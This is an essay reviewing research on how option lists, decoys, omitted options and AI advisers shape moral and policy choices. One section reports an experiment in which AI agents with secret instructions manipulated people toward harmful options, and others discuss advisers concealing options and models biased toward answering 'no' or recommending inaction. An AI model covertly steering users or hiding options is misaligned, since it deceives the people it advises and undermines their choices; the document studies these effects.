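No experiment appears to have asked people to write their own options and then measured an attraction or compromise effect, in moral choices or any others. In the closest test, Carlson and Bond (2006, *Improving Preference Assessment*) asked students to choose a holiday hotel. Before seeing any hotels, some students listed features of a hotel's location, pool and services that might influence their decision. They listed features rather than hotels, so this tests only part of the proposal. In an earlier experiment, the researchers gave some students a ready-made description of possible features instead.

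| Preparation | Chose the target from two hotels | Chose the target when a decoy was present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 76% |
| Wrote their own list of features | 58% | 61% |
| None (earlier experiment) | 55% | 79% |
| Read a description of possible features (earlier experiment) | 82% | 75% |

Carlson and Bond think that people form opinions about features, such as "I like an indoor pool", as soon as they read or write them. A decoy then has less influence because people already have these opinions when they compare the hotels.

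The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The decoy raised the target's share by 3 points among students who wrote their own lists and by 20 points among those who didn't. Only the 20-point rise was statistically significant, and the paper doesn't report a test of the difference between the two. Judging from the percentages, each group had roughly 30 to 55 students, so the 17-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error.

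The earlier experiment also left little room for the decoy to raise the target's share, because reading about possible features raised it from 55 to 82 percent even without a decoy. The description seems to have influenced the choice by itself, which is a reason to let people write their own list.

It is also unclear whether the method would work for rescue plans. Carlson and Bond suggest that it may be less effective for features that people judge by calculation than for those they judge by feeling. Decoys work most reliably when options consist of numbers, so writing first might help least in the cases where decoys are most reliable. Knowing what one wants also doesn't always remove the influence of other options. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects*, people learned their preferences by experiencing the options, and the other options on the list still affected their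 choices, but in the opposite direction from usual.

In a direct test, half the participants would write down their aims and their own rescue plans, while the other half spent the same time on an unrelated task. Everyone would then choose from plan A, plan B and a decoy that favoured one of them. The final list would have to exclude the participants' own plans. Otherwise, a weaker decoy effect might only mean that people had found something better than A or B.

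### Thinking before an AI makes suggestions

Recent experiments have tested whether it matters if people think before or after they see an AI system's suggestions. The experiments measured ideas and arguments rather than choices from a list, so they are more relevant to omitted options than to decoys.

Qin and colleagues asked 60 people for ideas to support a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the others first had to write three ideas of their own. The second group's ideas overlapped less with the AI's (0.65 against 0.90 on the researchers' measure). Some of that reduction is to be expected, because this group wrote their first three ideas before seeing any of the AI's. They also submitted more ideas, 5.6 on average against 3.9, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and their ideas were no more varied.

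In Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, 393 participants faced a decision closer to ethics. They imagined that they were on a city council. A company that had contaminated the water offered to help clean it up if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some of them unreliable, and wrote an essay defending their decision. They scored points for valid arguments, for citing documents and for judging how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for errors.

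| When participants could use a chatbot | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third of the time | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

The best time to use the chatbot depended significantly on how long people had. With 10 minutes, people did better if they had it from the start than if they got it late. With 30 minutes, people who started without it scored higher on average, but none of the differences between individual groups was significant.

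When people had 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late also wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, with about as many arguments. Eight of the 48 people in the late-access group had given only arguments against the offer before the chatbot became available. They then added, on average, about two arguments in favour that also appeared in its answers.

Interviews suggest why early AI suggestions can hinder people's own thinking. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) said that when an AI's sentences appeared in their text, they stopped developing their own ideas and began judging the AI's, which took less effort. One participant typed quickly to stop suggestions from appearing. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), teams listed the benefits and risks of using AI for particular purposes. Some participants whose teams had AI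 help from the start felt unable to think freely, and preferred asking for hints to being given complete ideas. An AI can also ask for ideas instead of supplying them. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), one version of an assistant offered a relevant fact and asked the user to propose an alternative.

### Gaps in people's own lists

The main objection to the proposal is that people's own lists have gaps too, and some of these gaps come from their moral views. In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) asked people to judge whether various events were possible. When people had to answer quickly, they called immoral acts impossible more often than when they had time to reflect, as if a person who could steal were physically unable to. They made the same mistake about irrational acts, though less often. In *The moral landscape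 of war*, Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the effect for everyday situations.

Ignoring immoral options is often sensible. In TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips points out that nobody can consider every possible action, and that immoral ones are rarely good solutions. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviewed research from several fields and concluded that people by default consider actions that are likely and generally valuable. Psychologists call the options a person considers the "consideration set".

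The shortcut is a problem when the question is whether an act is moral. Suppose the official can't reach the owners of the boats in the next town. Taking the boats without permission is normally theft, so the official may never write it down, even though it might be justified if it would save 30 lives. The official would then have rejected it without weighing the reasons for and against. Phillips and Cushman tested judgements of possibility rather than written lists, so the size of this problem is unknown. Their results do suggest giving people time and asking them what they have ruled out.

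People may also become attached to what they write. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, those who began alone felt more ownership of the result (5.0 versus 4.0 out of 7). That might make them resist a decoy, but also a better option from someone else.

### A procedure

The following procedure combines these findings. No experiment has tested it as a whole.

| Step | What people do | Evidence |
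|---|---|---|
| 1. Aims | Each person writes down what the decision should achieve, then tries again after a warning that important aims are probably missing | Direct evidence that the warning produces more aims, from personal decisions |
| 2. Own options | Each person looks for actions that would serve each aim, then asks which actions they dismissed without thinking | Direct evidence for using aims, none for the final question |
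| 3. Pooling | Someone collects the options without names and groups near-copies together | Indirect evidence from longer shopping lists |
| 4. Outside options | The group sees the official list, expert proposals or an AI's suggestions, and adds to its own | Evidence that outside lists and late AI access fill gaps |
| 5. Separate rating | Each person rates every option against the aims, one at a time | Indirect evidence from prices |
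| 6. Comparison | The group compares the highest-rated options and gives reasons for its choice | No test as part of this procedure |

Pooling people's options makes the list longer, which may weaken decoys. In *Impact of choice set complexity on decoy effects*, attraction and compromise effects on people's grocery choices shrank as the number of options rose from three to nine. With nine options, the attraction effect was stronger in lists sorted by product features than in randomly ordered lists. A group should therefore avoid sorting its pooled list by, say, the number of lives saved. If the group later votes, putting near-copies together can keep similar options from splitting their supporters.

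*Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* reports that the surrounding options and wording affected people less when they stated a price for an option than when they chose between options, which is part of the case for rating options separately. This result may not apply to ethical choices, because people can base a price on what similar things cost, and a rescue plan has no market price. People who see one option at a time may also not know what is normal, as happened in Sher and McKenzie's salary experiment. Raters therefore need background information, such as how many people similar rescue plans usually save.

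In the last step, members can check whether they would make the same choice if the rejected options were removed. Alternatively, they can imagine regretting their choice, which weakened a decoy's influence in an earlier experiment with students.

The procedure takes time, and results from Zhi and colleagues suggest that starting alone can backfire when people have only ten minutes. A relief agency could complete the first two steps before hurricane season, while its officials have time to argue about whether they may take other people's boats.

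## AI advisers that write or highlight the options

An official who asks an AI system for rescue plans may get a list of plans, a recommendation, or both. The list can change which plan the official chooses, and the recommendation can depend on which plans the official mentioned when asking. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately.

### Highlighting treatments for sepsis

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI system highlights a few options on a longer list. They asked 228 American critical care physicians to decide how much fluid to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure.

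Each physician saw four to six difficult cases based on real patients, with 14 to 16 possible treatments for each. In all but one case, they also saw advice from an AI system, which estimated the risk of death under each treatment from the records of 100 similar patients. One group saw the single treatment with the lowest estimated risk. Another saw two or three low-risk "Options to Consider", and a third saw one to three high-risk "Options to Avoid". Five specialists had already rated every treatment without seeing the advice, and the researchers counted the top-rated treatments as optimal.

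| Advice shown | Chose a treatment the AI named (without AI, then with it) | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have been optimal if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 8.0%, 26.8% | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 15.6%, 38.5% | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 15.5%, 4.1% (poor advice only) | 42.9% | 43.2% |

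"Options to Consider" made physicians 23 percentage points more likely to choose the listed treatments, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Yet their decisions were about as good as without AI. More than half of the choices they made without AI weren't optimal, so many who switched to a listed treatment were probably giving up one that was no better.

Some "avoid" lists were poor too, because they named treatments that the specialists rated highly. Physicians who saw those lists chose the named treatments about a quarter as often as physicians without AI did.

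None of the three kinds of advice made decisions significantly better or worse than no advice, though a single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than an "avoid" list. Physicians who saw one recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. When it was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different use of drugs. Sivaraman and colleagues think a single recommendation prompts a physician to look at the patient again when it conflicts with their own view, while several options take more effort to interpret. But only seven physicians, five of whom had seen a single recommendation, wrote that the AI had made them think harder.

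Favouring a listed treatment can be reasonable, since its place on the list is evidence that it works. In the records of 6,928 other patients, the system's recommendations were associated with better outcomes overall than the original doctors' decisions. That advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. The experiment used cases of those kinds, so a physician who knew only the system's overall record would have trusted it too much.

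The experiment tested the effect of highlighting options rather than omitting them, because the physicians could still see and choose every treatment. Those given "Options to Consider" chose a treatment outside that list 61.5 percent of the time. A physician who disagrees with an "avoid" label at least knows the treatment is available. Everyone involved in these medical decisions also wanted the patient to survive, whereas officials choosing between rescue plans may disagree about what matters most.

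### Writing positions for a group

Some AI systems write the options as well. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might agree on. Each member first writes an opinion. A language model turns these opinions into many candidate statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Members then criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it in response. In tests in the UK, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time.

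The voting rule is the Schulze method, which, like ranked pairs, is independent of clones, so if the model writes ten near-copies of one statement, they won't split its support. But no voting rule can choose a statement that the model never wrote, and members don't see the drafts that the system discards based on predicted rankings.

A single statement may also leave a minority with nothing they agree with. Generative social choice, which Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces several statements instead. Suppose 100 residents write down what they think about air pollution, and the city wants five statements to represent them. Each statement is assigned to 20 residents. The method guarantees that no group of 20 or more residents would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level but all rate their assigned statements below it.

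The procedure looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the residents is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 residents who like it most, then repeats the search with the remaining 80.

To see why this works, suppose 20 residents would all rate another statement at least 7 out of 10, but all rate the one chosen for them below 7. All 20 were still waiting at the start of the first round in which the procedure set any of them aside, so the other statement's 20th-highest rating in that round was at least 7. The procedure chose a statement whose 20th-highest rating was at least as high, so everyone it set aside in that round rated the chosen statement 7 or higher. That group included at least one of the 20, which contradicts the supposition.

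The proof assumes that the AI can find the best possible statement and predict every resident's rating correctly, which real models can only approximate. In 2025, Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Ariel Procaccia extended the guarantees to searches that may only come close to the best statement.

In the original case study, about personalized chatbots, 93 of 100 participants felt that the five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". That is encouraging, but people can feel well represented by a statement without knowing that there is one they would like better. The guarantee also doesn't cover a group of ten residents who share an unusual view. It concerns how well the list represents people's opinions, so it doesn't ensure that the list contains the best policy.

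### Adding options to an AI's list

An AI system's own answer can also change when someone adds an irrelevant option. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and gives a probability for each label on a list. Most of the texts were customer requests, such as questions to a bank, and each had one correct label.

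The researchers compared the odds of the correct label against its strongest rival before and after adding a third label. They focused on texts for which Jev had given both labels at least a 5 percent chance. Every kind of added label shifted the odds by more than the random variation between identical requests, even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1 percent of the probability. The typical shift multiplied or divided the odds by 1.2 to 1.7, depending on the label added.

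Jev showed a similarity effect rather than an attraction effect. Adding a label that resembled the wrong answer lowered that answer's probability, which favoured the correct one. However, the added label was another wrong answer, not a plainly worse version of the one it resembled, so it is not closely comparable to the decoy in the hurricane experiment.

The researchers also added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, much like adding a blue bus to a choice between a car and a red bus. Under Luce's axiom, the correct label's probability should have fallen from 66 to about 49 percent. It fell only to 64 percent, close to what elimination by aspects predicts. But elimination by aspects also predicts that the paraphrase would receive half of the support for the two versions of the wrong answer, and it received only about a third.

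Longer lists caused larger shifts. When unrelated labels brought the total to 255, the odds typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.8, and Jev labeled 81.4 percent of texts correctly, down from 85.3 percent.

Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label almost eliminated the influence of the other labels. But picking the label with the highest probability of "yes" gave the correct answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the list. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69 percent with separate questions and 85 percent with the list.

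This was a test of text classification, so the trade-off may not apply to moral advice. Still, it is a reason not to rely only on separate ratings, which may miss differences that are clear when the options are side by side.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that language models give too much weight to options near the start of a list and choose less accurately as the list gets longer. Splitting the list into smaller groups and presenting the options in different orders made the models' choices more reliable.

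### Decoys and labels

The evidence on whether decoys influence language models is mixed. In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) tested four older models on choices such as which phone to buy or which candidate to hire. Adding a decoy changed how often models picked the target by +0.13 for the larger Llama 3 model, +0.10 for the smaller one and +0.04 for GPT-4o, but −0.39 for GPT-4o-mini.

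The negative result may not be a true repulsion effect. In the phone scenarios, the decoy could cost $600 when the other phones cost $800 or $900. Choosing the cheaper decoy would count against an attraction effect, even though that choice could be sensible. None of the scenarios was a moral dilemma.

AI systems can also respond strongly to the way a shop presents its products. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between two products on a shopping website, in more than 80,000 trials. Among people, labels such as "best seller" raised the chance of choosing a product by about 10 percentage points, and seeing it first raised the chance by 4 points. For some models, the effects of order, price, ratings or labels exceeded 90 points. A strong response to price or ratings isn't necessarily a mistake, because the models had no other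 information about what the shopper wanted. Choosing a product because it came first is harder to justify. The comparison with people is also limited, since only 30 took part.

Newer models are still sensitive to context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On average, the models chose the premium product more than twice as often when the question described the purchase as a treat or an upgrade as when it described the purchase as practical. But some of the practical descriptions mentioned a wish not to overpay, which is a good reason to recommend the cheaper product. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably less sensitive. The options were the same in each version, so the effect came from the surrounding words rather than the option set.

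### Questions that push an AI towards "no"

The wording of a question also affects moral advice from AI. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The question can be worded as whether to leave the call and help, or as whether to stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both versions is contradictory, because the first "no" means staying and the second means leaving.

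*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found this bias towards "no" in most of the language models tested, but not in people. It also found that the models recommended doing nothing in moral dilemmas more often than people did. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

The biases probably come from the further training companies use to turn models into chatbots. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that a version of Llama 3.1 without this training showed neither bias, while the chatbot version showed both strongly. Maier told Dolan that the team hadn't tested whether such advice changes what users decide.

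In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for inaction in 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can kill it painlessly. In the first version, the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second.

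The eight models answered "no" to both versions in 6 to 55 percent of pairs. In each of three model families, the larger model did so less often than the smaller one. These rates are probably higher than for moral dilemmas in general, because the researchers selected dilemmas on which AI-simulated philosophers disagreed. The average was 30 percent for the selected dilemmas and 17 percent for a random sample from the full set.

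The experiment also can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no", because "no" meant doing nothing in both versions. If either tendency leads the adviser to say "no" both ways, the person asking can get the outcome they want by presenting it as what will happen if nobody acts.

Asking the models to state a moral principle before applying it reduced the average rate of double "no" answers but led to more double "yes" answers. Asking them to answer, argue against that answer and then answer again increased the rate of double "no" answers. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has first answered in favour of inaction, its later reasoning tends to justify that answer. This resembles the argument for having people write down their aims before they see a list of options, but the evidence is about models rather than people.

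Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about the models' moral preferences don't hold up. If an adviser's verdict depends on such labels, it gives the official little reason to prefer one plan to another.

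### When an AI won't choose

Language models don't always choose one of the options. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two older OpenAI models for advice on the switch and footbridge cases 1,000 times each.

| Model and case | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, switch | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
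| o1-mini, switch | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Leaving out the last two columns would change the results considerably. The o1-mini model approved of pushing the man in 40 percent of all its replies, but in 67 percent of the replies that said yes or no. Someone who saw only the second figure would think the model usually favours pushing, but in most conversations it did not recommend pushing.

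Researchers sometimes press for an answer instead. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* repeated the request when a model refused and told it to choose one of the available options. This makes it easier to compare models with people who had to choose, but it counts a refusal followed by a choice the same as an immediate choice.

### Finding the options an AI leaves out

These experiments measure how AI systems respond to options or highlight them, not which moral or policy options a system leaves out when it writes the list itself. The closest evidence comes from a 2025 study in which Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked Americans whether AI answers to contested questions represented their views. On average, the answers covered fewer than half of the distinct viewpoints. This is only indirect evidence about missing options, because an answer can describe a view without proposing any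 action.

To audit which options an AI adviser omits, researchers would need a longer list to compare with the AI's. For the hurricane case, they could collect plans from officials, residents, rescue workers and several AI systems, then merge near-duplicates. They could then ask the adviser for plans many times and count how often it mentions each plan on the merged list, because a single answer might leave out an option by chance. People with no stake in the results could rate how useful the missing plans are, since leaving out a useless plan does no harm.

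Which options an adviser leaves out would matter as much as how many. It might suggest borrowing boats from the next town but never suggest taking them without permission, and people may overlook that option too. A combined list from people and AI systems could then have the same gap, so the researchers should also ask some contributors to look for plans that break ordinary rules.

A further experiment could measure how leaving out an option affects people's choices. Every official would get the same facts about the flood, including the boats in the next town. The first group's list of options would include taking the boats, the second's would include it with a label advising against it, and the third's would leave it out. Everyone could write in their own plan. If officials in the first group often chose the boats but those in the third rarely wrote them in, leaving the option out would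 have changed the decision. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether officials choose the boats less often when the option carries a warning or when it isn't listed.

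## Whether an adviser could settle a moral verdict by choosing the list

An adviser that decides which options people see might determine their moral verdict without arguing for it. In the hurricane case, officials who never hear about the boats in the next town can't choose to use them, however carefully they compare plans A and B. The argument that an adviser could do this has four premises.

1. People who are deliberating choose mostly from the list in front of them.
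2. The adviser controls that list.
3. What is on the list changes which verdict wins.
4. The people deliberating neither notice what is missing nor put it back.

If all four are true, the adviser determines which verdict people reach, though not whether it is the right one.

### Staying on the list

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) presents an economic model of online shopping based on evidence that people compare only a few products and that the shop's display affects which ones. In the model, shoppers without AI compare the two products that a platform displays. With an AI assistant that searches the whole market and shortlists two, shoppers still compare only two products, but different ones. This can help them, because the shortlist may include a better product that the platform doesn't sell.

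People don't always choose from the shortlist they are given. Most physicians in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues chose treatments outside the AI's "Options to Consider", but they could see the other treatments on the screen. Officials whose adviser leaves out the boats would have to think of that option themselves before they could choose it.

### Controlling the list

An adviser who knows of more options than the person asking can always hide some. In Piermont's *Iterated Revelation* (2023), a theory of how to get experts to disclose options, an expert can act like someone who knows of fewer options, and nobody can prove the expert knows of more.

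Piermont's example is an investor who doesn't realise that exchange rates matter. The investor's best plan is to hold one asset whatever happens, which is worth 3 to the investor and 2 to the broker on average. If the broker explained exchange rates, the investor could choose a plan worth 5 to the investor but only 1 to the broker, so the broker keeps quiet. The broker would speak up if the investor first promised to keep the old plan unless the broker agreed to replace it. The best new plan that the broker would accept is worth 4 to the investor and 3 to the broker. (Piermont prints a different plan at this step, but by the paper's own payoffs it would be worth only 2 to the investor.)

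Piermont proves that any arrangement that guarantees full disclosure is equivalent to one with this kind of veto. A politician probably couldn't credibly promise a scientific adviser such a veto, and without a credible promise, no arrangement guarantees full disclosure. For a moral decision, the veto would also give the adviser more power over the verdict.

An adviser can change the list without having a hidden aim. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an adviser that may misread the list. Someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on a topic may get one from a political science journal, because the AI defines economics more broadly than they do. In the model, the adviser turns the list it receives into its own version, which may omit some options and include others that nobody offered. It then recommends the option it ranks highest in that version. The model requires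 only that adding options to the list never removes any from the adviser's version.

Suppose the adviser recommends the hospice when the council lists a hospice and a youth centre, but recommends the youth centre when the council adds a library. This violates property alpha and looks inconsistent. In the model, the adviser could have had the same ranking throughout. The hospice must have been in the adviser's version of both lists, so the adviser ranks the youth centre above the hospice and must have missed the youth centre on the shorter list.

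Kops and Tsakas prove that an adviser's sticking to options on the list reveals nothing by itself about its preferences, even though such an adviser may seem safer. It may have considered only the option it recommended, in which case any ranking would have led to the same recommendation. This result holds without the requirement about adding options. With that requirement, an adviser that stays on the list must consider everything on it, and its recommendations reveal its full ranking. The model is purely theoretical and assumes that people know the true list. A council that gets its list from the adviser is in a weaker position, because it has nothing to compare the adviser's version with.

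### Adding, omitting and persuading

An adviser has much more power to change a verdict by omitting an option than by adding a decoy. Suppose a decoy moves five people in 100 from the leading option to its rival. It can turn a 52–48 result into 47–53, but only narrow a 60–40 result to 55–45. A decoy reverses a result only if the share of people it moves is more than half the winner's lead.

Now suppose 45 people support A, 35 support B and 20 support C, and the option with the most votes wins. The adviser leaves out A. A fraction *r* of A's supporters write it in anyway, and two-thirds of the rest move to B. A wins only if

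$$45r > 35 + 30(1-r)$$

which means that *r* must exceed 65/75, or about 0.87. The next table shows the result for different values of *r*.

| Share of A's supporters who restore it | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 65 | 35 | B |
| 50% | 22.5 | 50 | 27.5 | B |
| 80% | 36 | 41 | 23 | B |
| 90% | 40.5 | 38 | 21.5 | A |

Leaving an option off the list can defeat it even when a clear majority supports it. If A had 60 supporters, B 25 and C 15, an unlisted A would still lose unless about 65 percent of its supporters wrote it in. All these numbers are invented, and the real share of supporters who would write A in, *r*, would depend on how easily they could think of it and write it in.

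Suppose a group would choose A from a list of A, B and C, and would choose B if A were left out. An adviser who wanted B to win could omit A, but one who wanted C to win would have to omit both A and B, and people might become suspicious of a list with only one option. Adding a near-copy of A could also make A lose by splitting its vote, unless the group uses a voting rule that prevents this.

An adviser can also change people's choices without changing the list. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a friend. Each problem had four options, one of which the researchers designed to be the best. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns and then rated them again. Some agents tried to help, while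 others had secret instructions to promote a particular harmful option.

With the secretly instructed agents, people switched to a harmful option in about 60 percent of purchase decisions and 42 percent of emotional ones. With the helpful agent, they switched in either 28 or 36 percent of purchase decisions (the paper's results and abstract give different figures) and 13 percent of emotional ones. Giving an agent a list of psychological tactics made little difference to how often people switched.

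These effects are much larger than the five-point decoy effect, so a complete list doesn't protect people from a persuasive adviser. But others can check a record of the persuasion for misleading arguments, which they wouldn't find if the adviser had only left out an option. Some people also notice the persuasion themselves. Of those who discussed purchases with the agent that had a list of tactics, 29 percent mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being prompted.

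### Noticing and repairing a gap

People are often bad at noticing what is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of reasons why a car might not start. People were "quite insensitive" to what the diagrams left out, even though the diagrams included a branch for "all other problems". *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions. They caught factual errors at about the same rate, so omissions may be no harder for people to spot than factual errors.

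Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested whether people notice missing arguments. They asked 1,261 Americans whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. One group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and only one side's arguments. They felt as well informed as the first group, and were more confident in their recommendations (71 versus 65 out of 100). In the first group, 55 percent recommended merging, compared with about 88 percent of those who read only arguments for it and 23 percent of those who read only arguments against it.

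Some of the people who had read one side then read the other. Overall, their recommendations now matched those of the first group. This supports only half of the fourth premise, because people didn't notice that arguments were missing but did take account of them once they saw them.

The table above assumes that each of A's supporters has to restore it alone. In an open discussion, if one person mentions A and the chair adds it to the ballot, all 45 supporters can vote for it. Suppose each person independently has a 5 percent chance of thinking of A and mentioning it. The chance that nobody in a group of n people does so is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36 percent for 20 people and 5 percent for 60.

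Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on abortion law added to a list of options it was given. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) planned to agree on the issues and wording before voting. The chair and secretariat drafted at least one ballot with expert advisers and limited it to two options, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Explanation of Draft Ballot 3* (posted online in 2023). Another draft listed eight possible grounds for legal abortion. The Assembly added "socio-economic reasons", and the list grew to 13, according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly add 'socio-economic reason'*.

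Campaigners may have helped members spot the gap. Amnesty International had complained about the draft the day before, in *Organisation concerned at gaps in tomorrow's draft ballot paper options*. Discussion didn't always change a ballot. The Journal reported that one ballot gained a reference to "the rights of the pregnant woman" after members discussed it, while the wording of another stayed the same.

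### When everyone asks the same adviser

The calculation for 20 and 60 people works only if people think of A independently of one another. That is unlikely if everyone has consulted the same adviser. Suppose that half the time the adviser's list is so convincing that nobody looks further, and the other half of the time each person has a 10 percent chance of mentioning A. Each person's overall chance is still 5 percent. But the chance that nobody mentions A is 56 percent for 20 people and 50 percent for 60, and it never falls below 50 percent, however many people take part.

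Using different AI systems may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

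Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the models may not always have been wrong to agree in rejecting them.

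According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), one likely reason for the similarity is that companies train models on overlapping data and fine-tune them in similar ways. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports average similarities of 71 to 82 percent between different models' answers to open-ended questions, which are closer to requests for a list of options. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the same general pattern across 13 languages, so asking in another language may not help much.

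Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarity scores are hard to interpret, because two answers to the same question can score highly even when they express different ideas. When they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, about 80 percent of the 750 responses compared it to a river, but 36 other comparisons appeared. Many of the rarer ones came from models that offered several metaphors at once. An option missing from an adviser's first answer may therefore appear if people ask for more, though nobody has shown that this works for moral options.

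### What a fair list could be

A fair list can't include every possible option, because there is no limit to them. For example, a council could divide its grant between the hospice and the youth centre in countless ways.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, limit the total length of a list of opinions and divide the space in proportion to support. In their example, nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite. Giving both views equal space can be highly misleading because it makes them look equally common. Under their standard, the majority's view would get nine-tenths of the space.

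That makes sense for a summary of public opinion, but not for a ballot, where an option needs to appear only once. A ballot also shouldn't leave out an option just because few people support it now, since it might gain support in discussion. This makes AI summaries a risky basis for a ballot. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority views.

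Another standard would be to list the best option for each aim that people think matters. The council's list might then include home visits to reduce loneliness, even if nobody had campaigned for them. But this standard could miss a compromise that is second best for every aim.

A stricter standard is that no missing option would win if people added and discussed it. The council can't check every possible option, but it could ask outsiders for proposals and see whether any proposal beats the current winner. It would also need to seek proposals on behalf of people who can't take part, such as patients too ill to attend.

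### Decisions that are hard to reopen

Omitting an option does more harm when a decision is permanent, because people can't add the option at a later review. If the council overlooks home visits this year but can revisit its decision, someone can propose them next year. If each review involves 20 new people, each with an independent 5 percent chance of mentioning the missing option, the chance that it is still missing falls from 36 percent after one review to about 5 percent after three.

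Some choices about humanity's long-term future might be permanent, such as a constitution for settlements beyond Earth that later generations could not amend. Many of the people affected would not yet exist, so they couldn't add options. The decision-makers would probably consult more widely than a council does, but this would help less if everyone relied on the same advisers.

For such a decision, the list should include waiting and adopting a temporary rule. Either could give people time to find an option they had missed. But waiting also has drawbacks, and an opportunity may disappear in the meantime, so people should weigh it against the other options instead of assuming it is safe.

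### Safeguards

Someone who learns of an option they had missed has reason to suspect there are others, as *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes. Consulting several advisers helps if they miss different options. But according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), counting the companies behind a group of AI systems may overstate how different those systems are. A council could test its advisers on past decisions to see whether they miss the same options.

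Asking a second AI to check the first one's list is a weaker safeguard. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models spotted wrongly added items six to seven times as often as wrongly omitted ones. A reviewer can see an added item and question it, but has to think of a missing one. The models were better at judging whether an item belonged on a list than at writing the whole list, which suggests letting people propose options and using AI to assess them. However, the tests used word lists and computer code, and mostly required models to answer without reasoning first.

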